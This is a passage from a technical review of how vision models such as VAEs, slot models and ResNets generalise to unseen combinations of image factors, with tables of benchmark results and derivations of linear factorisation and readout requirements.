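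| Robot finger, missing hues | hue | hue | predict the other factors | weaker |
| Robot finger, photographs | real camera images | real camera images | predict the other factors | minor at best |
| Four image sets, shifted splits | values or combinations | values or combinations | predict all factors | positive, but supervised networks do better |
| dSprites and Shapes3D, missing blocks | values or combinations | no readout | redraw the image | none |

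A disentangled encoder has learned to separate the factors in its training images, and a readout can use this separation. But training does not ensure that the encoder will separate them in the same way for a new kind of image. The order of the table is consistent with this explanation, although the rows also differ in task, dataset and type of readout. A cleaner experiment would use one set of encoders and one readout, and vary only whether the held-out colours appear in the encoder's training images. The robot-finger experiments come closest, but their two tests use different hues and give the readout different numbers of familiar hues.

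### Correlation among models and benefit from a method

Across the four disentanglement methods, Schott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between D and the R² of the readout, and a rank correlation of 0.67. The strength of the relationship varied with the dataset and the split, and it was not statistically significant for recombination on Shapes3D (p = 0.14).

These methods still did worse than networks trained on the labels, which is consistent with the correlation. Suppose three β-VAEs have D scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and R² scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The two scores correlate perfectly, but a supervised network with an R² of 0.5 beats all three. The correlation helps in choosing among β-VAEs, but the choice of training method should be based on the R² scores themselves.

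The correlation also doesn't establish that disentanglement improves transfer even among β-VAEs. Some encoders may simply be better at capturing the factors, which could raise both D and the transfer score. To check for this, an evaluator can take the in-distribution score into account with a partial correlation. If D has a correlation of a with the in-distribution score, and the in-distribution score has a correlation of b with the transfer score, the correlation that remains is

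(0.63 − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a and b are both 0.8, this is (0.63 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about −0.03, so the apparent effect of disentanglement disappears. If they are both 0.5, it is (0.63 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.51, and most of the effect remains. Readers can do this calculation if the evaluator publishes the three scores for every model.

A second problem is that Schott and colleagues calculated D on test images as well as training images. If an encoder separates the factors in training images but mixes them in unfamiliar ones, the mixing lowers D and also makes the readout worse. Part of the correlation may therefore come from measuring the same failure twice. Calculating D only on images like those used in training would show whether disentanglement predicts transfer.

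Their readout scored near-perfectly when given the true factor values, but this does not show that a disentangled encoder would solve the benchmark. The true values are correct even for the images held out of training, and an encoder trained on the remaining images is not guaranteed to infer those values correctly.

### More pressure to disentangle, and codes made of symbols

The studies so far mostly compared VAEs with different degrees of disentanglement. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, added a different kind of model, the emergent-language autoencoder. Its encoder turns each image into a message of discrete symbols, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the message. The meanings of the symbols are learned during training rather than set in advance. In one version, a message has up to ten symbols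 from a vocabulary of 256, so it can carry at most 80 bits. The hope is that the network will reuse symbols for recurring parts of images, as people reuse words.

Xu and colleagues trained these models, as well as β-VAEs and a related VAE variant, on a random tenth of the images in dSprites and in the photographic version of MPI3D. They limited the dSprites orientations to less than 90 degrees to avoid ambiguous labels. They then froze each encoder and trained linear readouts with 100 to 1,000 labels.

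For the VAEs on dSprites, a larger β raised the disentanglement scores but lowered the accuracy of the readouts. In most cases the best value of β was 0, which removes the penalty. Readouts usually did better on layers just before or after the ten latents than on the latents themselves. With 100 or 500 labels, the emergent-language models beat every VAE. Their lead on MPI3D grew when Xu and colleagues halved the number of unlabelled training images.

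This seems to conflict with the puzzle experiments, where disentanglement helped most when there were few examples. Information loss may explain some of the difference. A strong penalty can make an encoder drop factors that change few pixels, but van Steenkiste and colleagues report that their encoders mostly rebuilt the images well. A linear readout from only ten latents also recovers a factor poorly if the encoder stores it in a curved or mixed form. The choice of disentanglement scores matters too. Xu and colleagues used D and the MIG, among others, but not the FactorVAE score, which was the best early predictor in the puzzle experiments.

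The evidence about new combinations is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each combination of factors has one image, so every random split puts new combinations in the test set. Schott and colleagues use such a split only as their in-distribution baseline. Even with a tenth of dSprites in training, about 57 percent of the test images away from the edges of the grid have a training neighbour one step away, so a readout can still rely heavily on similarity. The results show that emergent-language models learn efficiently from few images and few labels, but not whether they also handle a missing block of combinations better.

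Linear readouts did not work well on the messages themselves either. The good results came from a layer after the message, where a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step) had turned the symbols back into a list of continuous numbers. Scores fell when Xu and colleagues fixed the message length and removed the random sampling of symbols, so the advantage depends on more than the use of symbols.

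### Results since 2022

Later work has mostly confirmed that disentanglement alone does not enable models to handle new combinations of factors. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) describes the two as largely decoupled in earlier studies, and Uselis and colleagues call the evidence for a link mixed or limited.

Camposampiero and colleagues tested the supervised part of the question again in 2025, with more than 5,000 training runs. Their results on dSprites and Shapes3D resemble those of Schott and colleagues, but their models did much better on the MPI3D photographs. They used different networks and image processing, and treated every factor as a set of categories, so they do not identify the cause. Using categories could matter for the six object colours, which Schott and colleagues scored as numbers.

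All models failed on values absent from training. This failure is weak evidence about their representations, because a classifier trained with no examples of a category learns never to predict it. Regression, which the earlier study used, at least lets a model predict values outside the training range.

The more surprising result comes from networks with a separate part for each factor. In the strictest version, each factor has its own complete network, so the labels for colour cannot affect how the model learns shape. A smaller version gives each factor its own first layer and output layer and shares everything in between. The table compares both with an ordinary network of the same basic design (ResNet-18). Each score is the percentage of images with held-out combinations for which the model got every factor right. CLEVR and I-RAVEN are two other sets of generated images.

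| Image set | Ordinary network | Separate first and last layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.59 | 54.02 | 70.76 |
| Cars3D | 33.90 | 43.90 | 46.70 |
| CLEVR | 24.68 | 54.30 | 53.98 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.30 | 66.23 | 76.12 |

Separate networks add three to six times as many parameters as the ordinary network has in total, so their size could account for some of the gain. The smaller version adds only 6.4 to 16 percent, so size is unlikely to explain its improvement. Separating the factors does seem to help here, but the separation comes from labels and the design of the network, and Camposampiero and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee a disentangled representation. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier findings about unlabelled training. The method is also far from solving the problem, since fewer than half of the answers on Cars3D were fully correct.

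Separating objects rather than factors has had mixed success. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested a model that divides an image among several "slots" and redraws each slot separately. The model rebuilt new combinations of shape and colour in Shapes3D, where disentangled VAEs had failed badly. On dSprites, it failed when half of the heart's rotations were missing from training. Giving the heart its own slot separates it from the background but leaves its shape and rotation entangled.

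*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) reports a clearer success. The network learns several tasks at once and passes information through groups of units in which only the strongest unit stays active, so each group comes to represent one factor as a category. A small network trained on 100 samples of the resulting codes reached an AUC of 0.987 on combinations absent from its training. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) As with the networks that have separate parts, the tasks pushed the network to separate the factors, whereas the VAEs trained without labels had no such tasks.

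## Finding which part of the model fails

A low score on held-out combinations does not show which part of the model failed. The encoder may give a red square the representation of a red heart, or the encoder may represent the square correctly and the readout misclassify it. In a model that reconstructs images, the decoder takes the place of the readout and can draw the wrong image from a correct representation.

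### Checking the encoder, then the readout

The check makes sense only if the model does well on familiar combinations and the held-out image contains the answer. The evaluator first works out where the image's representation should be. In a disentangled model, a red square should have the usual value for red in the colour latent and the usual value for squares in the shape latent, and the training images supply both averages. If the factors do not have separate latents, the evaluator can assume linear factorisation and combine three familiar representations:

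expected z(red square) = z(blue square) + z(red heart) − z(blue heart).

Any other factors, such as size, should be the same in all four pictures.

Next, the evaluator encodes the real red square and measures how far it is from the expected place. If squares average m_s on the shape latent and hearts average m_h, then

t = (z − m_s) / (m_h − m_s)

is 0 for an image in the squares' place and 1 for an image in the hearts' place. The spread of t among familiar squares shows how much deviation is normal.

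Finally, the evaluator skips the encoder and gives the expected representation directly to the readout or decoder. If the answer is now right, the encoder caused the mistake. If it is still wrong, the readout or decoder has a fault, and the encoder may have one too.

In the hearts and squares example, the entangled encoder outputs (c, c × s). The expected place for the red square is (−1, −1) + (1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (1, −3), but the encoder outputs (1, 1). The fitted readout gives a shape score of 1 ("square") at (1, −3) and −3 ("heart") at (1, 1). The error therefore comes from the encoder, since the readout is correct at the expected place.

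A linear readout that fits the three training pictures always passes this last check, because its score at the expected place is the same sum of training scores, 1 + (−1) − (−1) = 1. So the check is informative only for decoders and nonlinear readouts. An encoder fault doesn't mean the encoder has lost the factor, because a nonlinear readout may still recover it.

### Where encoders put the missing images

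Montero and colleagues (2021) found that a decoder could not draw combinations of factors missing from its training data, even when given the true factor values. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the encoder fails too. It used the earlier task of redrawing one image with a single property taken from another, because that task produces highly disentangled models, in which it is clear where a new image should fall in the latent space.

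Their training data left out squares in the right half of dSprites, pills (capsule shapes) in about half of the hues in Shapes3D, and cylinders in half the positions of one arm joint in MPI3D. For each model, they plotted the shape latent against the latent for the other factor. Familiar combinations formed a neat grid. The missing combinations were more scattered and had shifted towards familiar ones, strongly on dSprites and Shapes3D and less on MPI3D. As in the 2021 study, the reconstructed images usually got only the shape wrong. One model had an almost perfect disentanglement score on dSprites (0.999999), but its reconstruction error rose from 7.5 on training images to 367 on the missing squares. Showing every shape equally often during training did not prevent the failures.

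The decoder might still have caused the failure, because it had been trained together with the encoder, so Montero and colleagues ran two more tests. In one, they removed the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true factor values. In the other, they trained a decoder on all of dSprites, froze it, and attached a new encoder that they trained without the squares on the right. This decoder had already learned to draw squares there, so any failure had to come from the encoder. In both tests, the encoder still misplaced the combinations missing from its training data.

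This is good evidence that encoders fail on their own, and it fits the pull towards the training mean that Schott and colleagues measured. However, Montero and colleagues judged the placement mostly from plots, so their results do not show how the size of the encoder's error compares across image sets, which a number such as t would show.

### Which pairs of factors are hard

Montero and colleagues propose that the difficulty depends on whether two factors affect the same pixels. In Shapes3D, floor hue and wall hue affect separate parts of the image, so a model can learn each one from its own pixels. Shape and position both affect the same pixels, so a model has to learn how they combine.

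Shape and colour also combine in this way. Suppose someone tries to make a red square by taking the pixels of a blue square, adding those of a red heart and subtracting those of a blue heart. The result is red where the shapes overlap, but the corners of the square that the heart doesn't cover stay blue. The same arithmetic gives exactly the right image for floor and wall hues.

To test the idea, Montero and colleagues left out pairs of factors that affect separate pixels. The table compares these tests with the earlier ones for Wasserstein autoencoders (WAEs). WAEs resemble VAEs but require only the combined representations of all images, not those of each image, to follow the standard bell curve. Each row shows the result for the more disentangled of two WAEs.

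| Image set | Combinations left out | Same pixels? | Error, training | Error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | pills in about half the hues | yes | 5.9 | 214.4 |
| Shapes3D | warm floors with cold walls | no | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| MPI3D | cylinders in half of one joint's range | yes | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| MPI3D | cylinders and spheres on salmon | no | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The Shapes3D comparison is somewhat biased towards the hypothesis, because the harder test removed a larger share of the images and used fewer hues. In MPI3D, the easier test removed more of the images than the harder one (one sixth against one eighth), but its error still rose less. Error can also rise sharply on the easy pairs. The other WAE for floors and walls had an error of 5.9 in training and 32.9 on the missing combinations.

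Another possible explanation is that shape is a category, and continuous latents represent categories badly. Montero and colleagues tried a model with discrete latents, and it failed too. But that model was also poorly disentangled, so its failure is weak evidence against this explanation.

They state that all their main failures involved shape, but the model also failed in an additional test where shape didn't vary. Each image in that test contains a single circle, and only its horizontal and vertical position change. When the top right corner was missing from training, the error rose from 114 to 4,313. When a central patch was missing, it rose only from 116 to 158. The corner result fits the explanation about shared pixels, since both coordinates determine which pixels the circle covers. The central patch was probably easier because positions seen in training surround it. The model also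 failed in the centre when they added a second shape and left only one of the two shapes out of the centre during training.

### Drawing a spot from exact coordinates

The circle model's decoder receives the coordinates of every pixel. With an ordinary decoder, a model can fail even on the central patch. The experiments in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* use no encoder. A convolutional network, which builds an image by applying small filters across it, receives exact x and y coordinates and must draw a blurred spot there. Training covers every x and every y but leaves out a central block of (x, y) pairs.

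The coordinates reach the network through separate inputs, so the factors are perfectly disentangled at the start. In one version, each coordinate is a single number. In others, each coordinate has a row of inputs, and the active inputs mark its value. The network failed in the missing block in every version.

It drew several spots instead of one. For a point in the missing block, it combined remembered spots from the same column with remembered spots from the same row. The paper describes the output as approximately

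D(x, y) ≈ D(x, average y) + D(average x, y),

where D is the network's drawing and "average" means the average of the input codes seen in training. Similarities between the drawings followed the same pattern. A new drawing resembled a familiar one if x or y matched, whereas a correct drawing would require both to match.

The researchers then looked for the layer where the coordinates mix. They measured how each layer's activity changes after a small step in x and after a small step in y. If g_xy is the dot product of the two changes, and g_xx and g_yy are their squared lengths, the factorisation score is

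1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy).

The score is 1 if the changes are at right angles and 0.5, its minimum, if they are identical. The score and the accuracy of linear readouts for x and y both declined gradually through the layers. Turning coordinates into pixels does not require this decline, because in a correct drawing of a round spot away from the edges, the two changes are at right angles and a weighted sum of the pixels gives the spot's centre exactly.

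One fix is to change the architecture so that each value of x and each value of y gets its own pattern, the same size as the image. Penalties during training keep the patterns simple, and they become stripes, so x = 14 produces a vertical stripe at column 14 and y = 14 a horizontal one at row 14. Later layers only have to find where the stripes cross. This network drew correct spots even when the missing block was in a corner. Without the penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on missing ones. Drawing each coordinate in pixel space was therefore not enough without the penalties, and choosing a model by its error on familiar positions would have selected the one that did worst on missing positions.

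The other fix changes the training images. For images N pixels wide, the researchers added N images of vertical stripes and N of horizontal stripes, each showing only one coordinate. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at new coordinates. After also training on some spots outside the missing corner, the network drew a single spot inside that corner. The number of images needed for 90 percent accuracy grew in proportion to N with stripes and to N³ with spots alone.

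The stripes also pass through the missing corner, so the network is trained to light pixels there. This may explain some of the improvement, but it can't explain all of it, because the architectural fix worked without any stripes in the training images.

### From drawing to recognising

These results concern a decoder. A recogniser works in the opposite direction, turning many pixels into a few numbers, and never has to produce an unfamiliar image. To locate a single spot, it only needs to compute the weighted sum of pixel values that gives the spot's centre.

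But it still has to learn the weights. If pixels in the middle of the block stay dark throughout training, the data do not determine their weights. A linear readout with the smallest weights that fit would set them to zero and then give the same coordinates for every spot deep inside the block. The missing data can therefore harm recognition too, although the error would be repeated coordinates rather than a drawing with several spots.

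The encoders that Montero and colleagues trained without a decoder provide better evidence about recognition. They failed on factor combinations missing from training, but nobody has shown that their layers mix the factors the way the spot-drawing network's layers do. An evaluator interested in recognition should measure the encoder directly and use the spot experiment to suggest hypotheses.

### Models with a slot for each object

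A model can also draw missing combinations well without being able to recognise them. For example, the slot model from *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* redrew the missing pills in Shapes3D with an error of 9.8, compared with 180.3 for a WAE. Errors below about 20 tend to be hard to see on this dataset.

The model did less well on the missing heart rotations in dSprites, where it seemed to identify the shape and rotation but drew the details badly. Its average error was 3.1, well below 10, the level at which faults are supposed to become hard to see on dSprites.

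The paper's explanation is that the dip at the top of the heart looks different at every angle, so removing rotations also removes details that the decoder needs. To test this, the researchers made 960,000 images of pentominoes, the twelve shapes that five equal squares can form when joined edge to edge. All pentominoes consist of straight lines and right angles. They left half the rotations of four shapes out of the training images but included the other eight shapes at every angle, so the training images still contained lines and corners in every direction. They tested a WAE and a simplified model with one slot, which represents the shape and ignores the background.

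| Measure | WAE, familiar | WAE, missing | One slot, familiar | One slot, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing error | 5.30 | 10.55 | 1.11 | 2.15 |
| Shapes classified correctly (%) | 48.97 | 25.76 | 97.7 | 49.92 |
| Error in predicting rotation | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.022 | 0.42 |

The one-slot model redrew the missing rotations well, which supports the explanation about details. Yet its classification accuracy fell by half, and its rotation error rose about nineteenfold. The representation must contain enough information to redraw the shape, but the readouts trained on familiar combinations could not use it. Even on the training images, a linear readout could not identify all the shapes, and doing so required a small neural network.

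The model may be storing lines and corners and their positions without storing which pentomino they form. It also redrew shapes it had never seen, with an error of 2.6 on the missing shapes when three of the twelve were left out of training and 6.4 when six were. These redrawings are impressive, but a model that can copy any arrangement of lines and corners can draw a T without storing which pentomino it is. Each test used only one training run, so small differences between these numbers mean little.

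### Recognising images by inverting a decoder

If a decoder can draw new combinations, an evaluator can try to use it to correct the encoder. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*, argue that this approach has an advantage that encoders alone cannot match. (A later version turns the title into a question.)

Their argument starts from an image x = f(z), where z consists of slots z₁, …, z_K, such as one for an animal and one for the background. They assume that f has the form

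f(z) = Σₖ fᵏ(zₖ) + Σ c_α z^α.

The first sum gives each slot its own contribution to the image. The second allows limited interactions through products of latents up to a fixed degree. Earlier work proved that if two functions of this kind agree on the combinations seen in training, they also agree on the unseen ones. A decoder of this form that draws the training images correctly will therefore also draw the unseen combinations correctly.

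A designer can build a decoder of this form or penalise departures from it. In the simplest case, with no interactions, the effect of changing one slot must not depend on the others. The designer can enforce this even for unseen combinations, because they only recombine familiar slot values.

An encoder has no equally simple rule to follow. The images that f can produce form a thin surface in the space of all pixel values, and the constraint on the encoder applies only along that surface. Without images of the new combinations, the surface's location is unknown. Brady and colleagues also prove that if the number of pixels is at least the cube of the number of latents, an encoder that correctly inverts f can have almost any first and second derivatives at any one image. A general penalty on those derivatives would therefore not separate good encoders from bad ones.

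This shows that designers have no general way to guarantee that an encoder will succeed, though Brady and colleagues accept that training may happen to find one that does. The networks described earlier, with separate parts for each factor, had no decoder and still handled new combinations better than ordinary networks. The proof also assumes that rendering is smooth and reversible, which isn't true under heavy occlusion.

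They tested the argument on 43,520 images from the PUG family, showing 32 kinds of animals on ten backgrounds. One test left out pairings of animal and background, another pairings of animal and texture, and a third pairs of animals. All models were about 99.8 percent accurate on familiar combinations. Encoders trained from scratch did poorly on new backgrounds and somewhat better on new textures. Every encoder was nearly perfect on new pairs of animals, which never overlap in these images. This matches Montero and colleagues' finding that factors affecting separate pixels are easy to recombine.

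Brady and colleagues then used the decoder in two ways. Search starts from the encoder's estimate of z and adjusts it step by step to reduce the difference between the decoder's image and the real one. Replay shuffles slots from familiar images, decodes the new combinations into images and trains the encoder to recover the slots from them. Replay greatly improved accuracy on new backgrounds, and search improved it further. They used only search on textures, because a slot holds an animal together with its texture and shuffling slots cannot separate the two.

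In a related comparison on new backgrounds, replay scored 83.4 percent with a decoder that discouraged interactions between slots and 78.5 percent with a more flexible one. Two networks without decoders scored below 0.01 percent. Having a decoder with slots mattered far more than the theory's constraint on interactions between them. In another test, search helped a decoder without slots much less.

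Search reduces the drawing error, but it also favours representations that make the label classifier confident. Part of the gain may therefore come from the classifier, which makes search a less pure test of the decoder. Search is also slow, taking about five seconds per image (750 steps of 215 milliseconds for a batch of 32 images).

To diagnose an error, an evaluator can run search without the classifier term. If the drawing improves and the readout's answer becomes correct, the encoder's first guess caused the error. If the drawing becomes accurate but the answer stays wrong, the evaluator should examine the readout or check whether the decoder can draw the same image from a wrong representation.

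### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely fault | Confirming check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing squares land among familiar ellipses in the representation | Encoder | Give the expected representation to the decoder or a nonlinear readout and see whether the answer becomes right |
| The representation is in the expected place, but the answer is wrong | Readout | Retrain only the readout on all combinations and test it on other images |
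| The drawing is wrong even from exact factor values | Decoder | Compare it with familiar drawings that share one factor value, then add training images that show each factor alone |
| The model redraws a missing combination well but misclassifies it | Readout, or a representation that stores details without the category | Train readouts of increasing capacity on familiar combinations and test them on the missing ones |
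| A frozen decoder that can draw every combination still produces the wrong image | Encoder | Search for a better representation with the same decoder |
| The model fails only on pairs of factors that affect the same pixels | The model has not learned how the factors combine | Leave out an equal share of images for a pair that affects separate pixels |
| The model also fails on familiar combinations | Training or ambiguous images | Check the in-distribution score and look for near-identical images with different labels |

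## How training variety and pretraining change the result

The repairs described so far are applied to a model that has already failed. An evaluator can also change the training images or start from a model pretrained on a large, general image collection. Both help, but adding more images of the same kind mostly does not.

### More images of the same pairings

In a 2025 study of data scaling, Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, with one output layer for each of two factors. As in the design described earlier, each factor has n values and each value appears in k training pairings. In the basic test, n is 3 and k is 2, so the network trains on six of the nine pairings and is tested on the other three.

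The network was nearly 100 percent accurate on the seen pairings in every image set, but its accuracy often fell sharply on the unseen ones. The largest drop described was in Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in different colours, where accuracy in naming the digit fell by about 78 percent. In each image set, accuracy fell much less for at least one factor, and these smallest drops ranged from 3 percent to 17 percent (the latter for object hue in Shapes3D). Averaging over both factors would hide this difference. A plausible explanation is that the network learns the easier factor properly and then uses it as a clue to the harder one.

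Uselis and colleagues then gave the network four times as many images without adding any pairings. Training sets grew from 7,500 to 30,000 images for Shapes3D and Coloured MNIST, and reached 120,000 for dSprites and FunnySprites. Accuracy on unseen pairings was still 60 to 80 percent lower than on seen ones.

This experiment used k = 1, however, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks. If each colour appears with only one shape, the colour label always determines the shape label, so the two output layers learn what amounts to the same task. When their answers match in this way, at most one of them can be right about an unseen pairing, and average accuracy cannot exceed 50 percent. Much of the drop is therefore built into the design, and no number of images could remove it. A repeat on the MPI3D photographs is more convincing. It used k = 2, where the pairings do give the network a way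 to tell the factors apart, and extra images again brought no benefit. (The paper's general summaries give drops of 27 to 95 percent in one place and 60 to 80 percent in another. The narrower range comes from the k = 1 experiment.)

### More values and more pairings

Raising k while keeping n fixed improved accuracy on unseen pairings, and so did raising n. In one series k was always n − 1, so the share of pairings in training rose with n, from two thirds at n = 3 to nine tenths at n = 10, and either change could explain the improvement. But larger n also helped when k stayed fixed, even though the seen share then falls and guessing becomes harder. One possible explanation is that a network can easily memorise six pairings, but when there are dozens, treating the factors separately is easier.

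The next table gives accuracy on unseen pairings for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Image set | Pairings seen per value | Training images | ResNet-50 (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Coloured MNIST | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| FunnySprites | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 80.1 | 66.0 |
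| FunnySprites | 13 of 14 | 120,000 | not given | 57.3 |

On Coloured MNIST, doubling the number of pairings without adding images improved ResNet-50 by 29 points. The transformer did not improve on FunnySprites when the number of images doubled but the pairings stayed the same. Even when only one FunnySprites pairing in fourteen was missing, ResNet-50 got a fifth of its answers wrong, although its accuracy on seen pairings was about 99.7 percent.

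### Scoring linear factorisation

To find out what variety changes inside the network, Uselis and colleagues measured how closely its representations follow linear factorisation. If the factorisation is exact, the sum used earlier to check the encoder (red heart plus blue square minus blue heart) gives the representation of a red square, because the extra heart and the extra blue cancel. The score measures how well the vectors for separate factor values add up to the real representations. The evaluator first averages the representations of all images to get f̄. The vector for red is the average over all red images minus f̄, and the other values get their vectors in the same way. The predicted representation f̂(x) is f̄ plus the vectors for the values in image x, and

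R² = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖² / Σ‖f(x) − f̄‖².

A score of 1 means the sums are exact. This R² measures the fit of the representation, unlike the R² in earlier sections, which measured the accuracy of predictions of a factor.

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. The entangled encoder from the hearts and squares example outputs (c, c × s), where c is colour and s is shape. Averaged over all four pictures, the vector is (1, 0) for red, (−1, 0) for blue, and (0, 0) for both heart and square. Adding the vectors for red and square predicts (1, 0) for the red square, but the encoder outputs (1, 1). Every picture has a squared error of 1 and a squared distance of 2 from the average, so R² is 1 − 4/8, or 0.5. The additive half of the variation is all colour, and a linear readout for shape fails on the red square.

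### Three phases

Uselis and colleagues calculated this score for networks that had trained on different shares of the pairings. They also measured decodability, the accuracy of a linear readout trained on every pairing. They describe three phases:

| Share of pairings in training | Decodability | Form of the representation | Accuracy on unseen pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% | below 80% | entangled | about the level of guessing |
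| roughly 25 to 75% | reaches 100% | partly additive | 60 to 80% |
| over 75% | stays at 100% | R² above 0.8, different factors nearly at right angles | above 90% on most image sets |

The phase boundaries are approximate. The paper's summary starts the middle phase at 10 percent instead of 25, and the curves rise gradually. The order of the phases is more useful than their boundaries. Networks contain all the information about both factors well before they can use it on new pairings, and the additive structure develops last.

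The experiment does not prove that additive structure causes the better transfer, because training on more pairings could increase both. R² also covers seen and unseen pairings together, so when nine tenths of the pairings are in training, it mostly describes images like those the network has trained on. Calculating R² for the unseen pairings alone would make its link with transfer easier to judge.

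### Why two pairings per value can be enough

Uselis and colleagues proved that if a representation factorises exactly, two training pairings per value can be enough to classify all the others. For the 60 animals and 60 backgrounds in their PUG images, that means 120 of the 3,600 possible pairings.

The four-by-four layout shown earlier illustrates how this works. Red appears with shapes 1 and 2, blue with 2 and 3, green with 3 and 4, and yellow with 4 and 1. No training image shows a red shape 3, but

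z(red 3) = z(red 2) + z(blue 3) − z(blue 2).

Red and blue share shape 2, and blue also appears with shape 3. The same step works for all eight missing pairings. With more values, some pairings need a longer chain of, for example, five known representations instead of three. Real representations factorise only approximately, so errors can build up along the chain.

The proof solves for all the vectors at once, with one equation for each of the 2n pairings and one unknown vector for each of the 2n values. One equation is always redundant, although the paper states that they are independent. The pairings red 1, blue 2, green 3 and yellow 4 include every colour and every shape once, and so do the other four pairings, so the two groups have the same total. The redundancy is harmless because it only leaves open a constant vector that one could add to every colour and subtract from every shape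 without changing any image's representation. It also means that 2n − 1 pairings are enough if they link all the values. For hearts and squares, these are the three training pictures.

### When the pairings form separate blocks

Two pairings per value are not enough if the layout splits into blocks, like the one mentioned earlier in which colour gives away half of the answer:

| | Shape 1 | Shape 2 | Shape 3 | Shape 4 |
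|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | ■ | ■ | □ | □ |
| Blue | ■ | ■ | □ | □ |
| Green | □ | □ | ■ | ■ |
| Yellow | □ | □ | ■ | ■ |

Here, no colour appears with shapes from both blocks, so no chain leads from red to shape 3. Adding any vector v to red and blue and subtracting it from shapes 1 and 2 leaves the sums for all eight training pairings unchanged, but moves the predicted red shape 3 by v. The training images show the total difference between the blocks, but not how much of it comes from colour and how much from shape. More images of the same pairings cannot settle this, but if training also includes red shape 3, then red shape 4 is red shape 3 plus green shape 4 minus green shape 3.

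An evaluator can check a layout for separate blocks before training anything. The evaluator starts with one colour, marks every shape that appears with it, then marks every colour that appears with those shapes, and continues until there are no new values to mark. If any values are still unmarked, the layout has separate blocks.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes the encoder already factorises every pairing, including the missing ones. Networks trained from scratch came close to this only when they saw more than three quarters of the pairings. Two pairings per value may therefore be enough to fit a readout, but they are usually far too few to train the encoder.

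The training set must also be balanced, with the unlabelled factors varying in the same way in every pairing. Otherwise the average for red might include, for example, an effect of position.

Another assumption is that the vectors for the two factors together span 2n − 1 dimensions, which rules out most overlap between them. Ordered factors tend to violate it. In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues found that a single direction captured at least 95 percent of the variation among the vectors for the six dSprites sizes in a pretrained model, whereas independent vectors would need five. But a linear readout can still work in such a case. If a latent z equals the number of the size, the readout can give size j the score

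2jz − j² = z² − (z − j)²,

which is highest when j = z. One latent is then enough for any number of sizes, so the assumption is stricter than classification requires.

Finally, the proof builds its readout from the recovered vectors. The 2026 paper notes that ordinary training may not find this readout when factors have more than two values. In the linked layout, for example, a trained readout could raise the scores for shapes 1 and 2 on every red image. This causes no mistakes in training, because red appears only with those shapes, but it might make the readout misclassify a red shape 3 despite its outline.

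### What reliable transfer requires

The 2025 proof starts from linear factorisation and derives transfer to new pairings. The 2026 paper by Uselis and colleagues starts from reliable transfer and derives linear factorisation. It sets three requirements for a linear readout on a fixed encoder:

- **Divisibility.** For every combination of values, some possible representation would lead the readout to predict exactly that combination.
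- **Transferability.** A readout trained on any permitted training set classifies every combination correctly.
- **Stability.** Readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

The permitted sets can be the small ones described in the first section, or all sets with just over half of the combinations. Exactly half would not be enough, because such a set could consist entirely of hearts.

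For factors with two values each, these requirements lead to the result from the first section, an additive representation with different factors at right angles. The example of hearts and squares illustrates why. Standard training pushes a linear readout towards the boundary with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest training pictures on each side. We can scale the scores so that the nearest squares get 1 and the nearest hearts get −1.

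If the training set is a blue heart, a red heart and a blue square, the blue square is the only square, so it must lie on the edge of the margin and score exactly 1. Each of the other pictures is the only one of its shape in another permitted set. Stability requires the same readout for every permitted set, so both squares score 1, both hearts score −1, and colour has no effect on the shape score. The same reasoning applies to the colour score.

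The widest-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. In the set with two hearts and one blue square, this line starts somewhere between the hearts and ends at the blue square, so it either moves towards blue or leaves the colour unchanged. In the set with one blue heart and two squares, it starts at the blue heart and ends somewhere between the squares, so it either moves towards red or leaves the colour unchanged. The readout is the same for both sets, so the two lines have the same direction and length. This is possible only if neither line changes the colour, so both run from the blue heart to the blue square. The red heart and the red square are the same distance apart in the same direction, so changing a heart to a square always adds the same vector. Changing the colour does not affect the shape score, so the colour vector is perpendicular to the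 shape vector.

The converse also holds for two-valued factors. If the representation has this form, standard training on any permitted set produces a stable readout that transfers.

### How strong the stability requirement is

The result depends on stability, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. Readouts trained on different samples of real images would hardly ever agree exactly. Without stability, a boundary can pass very close to some images and shift whenever the training set changes, even though every answer stays correct. The paper gives examples in which linear readouts classify every combination perfectly although R² is as low as 0.32. So a model can do well on one recombination split without having an additive representation.

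The theory also assumes that only the readout is retrained, whereas in practice the encoder itself is trained on one particular training set. Uselis and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with requirements that hold approximately or on average instead of for every permitted set. Their description of an image as a list of values also leaves out relations. For example, a red square beside a blue heart has the same colours and shapes as a blue square beside a red heart. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) partly addresses this by testing newer encoders with questions about scenes with several objects.

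### Scores for CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

These ideas can be tested on pretrained encoders, which were not trained for the benchmark. CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching web images to their captions, while the DINO models learn from images without captions or labels.

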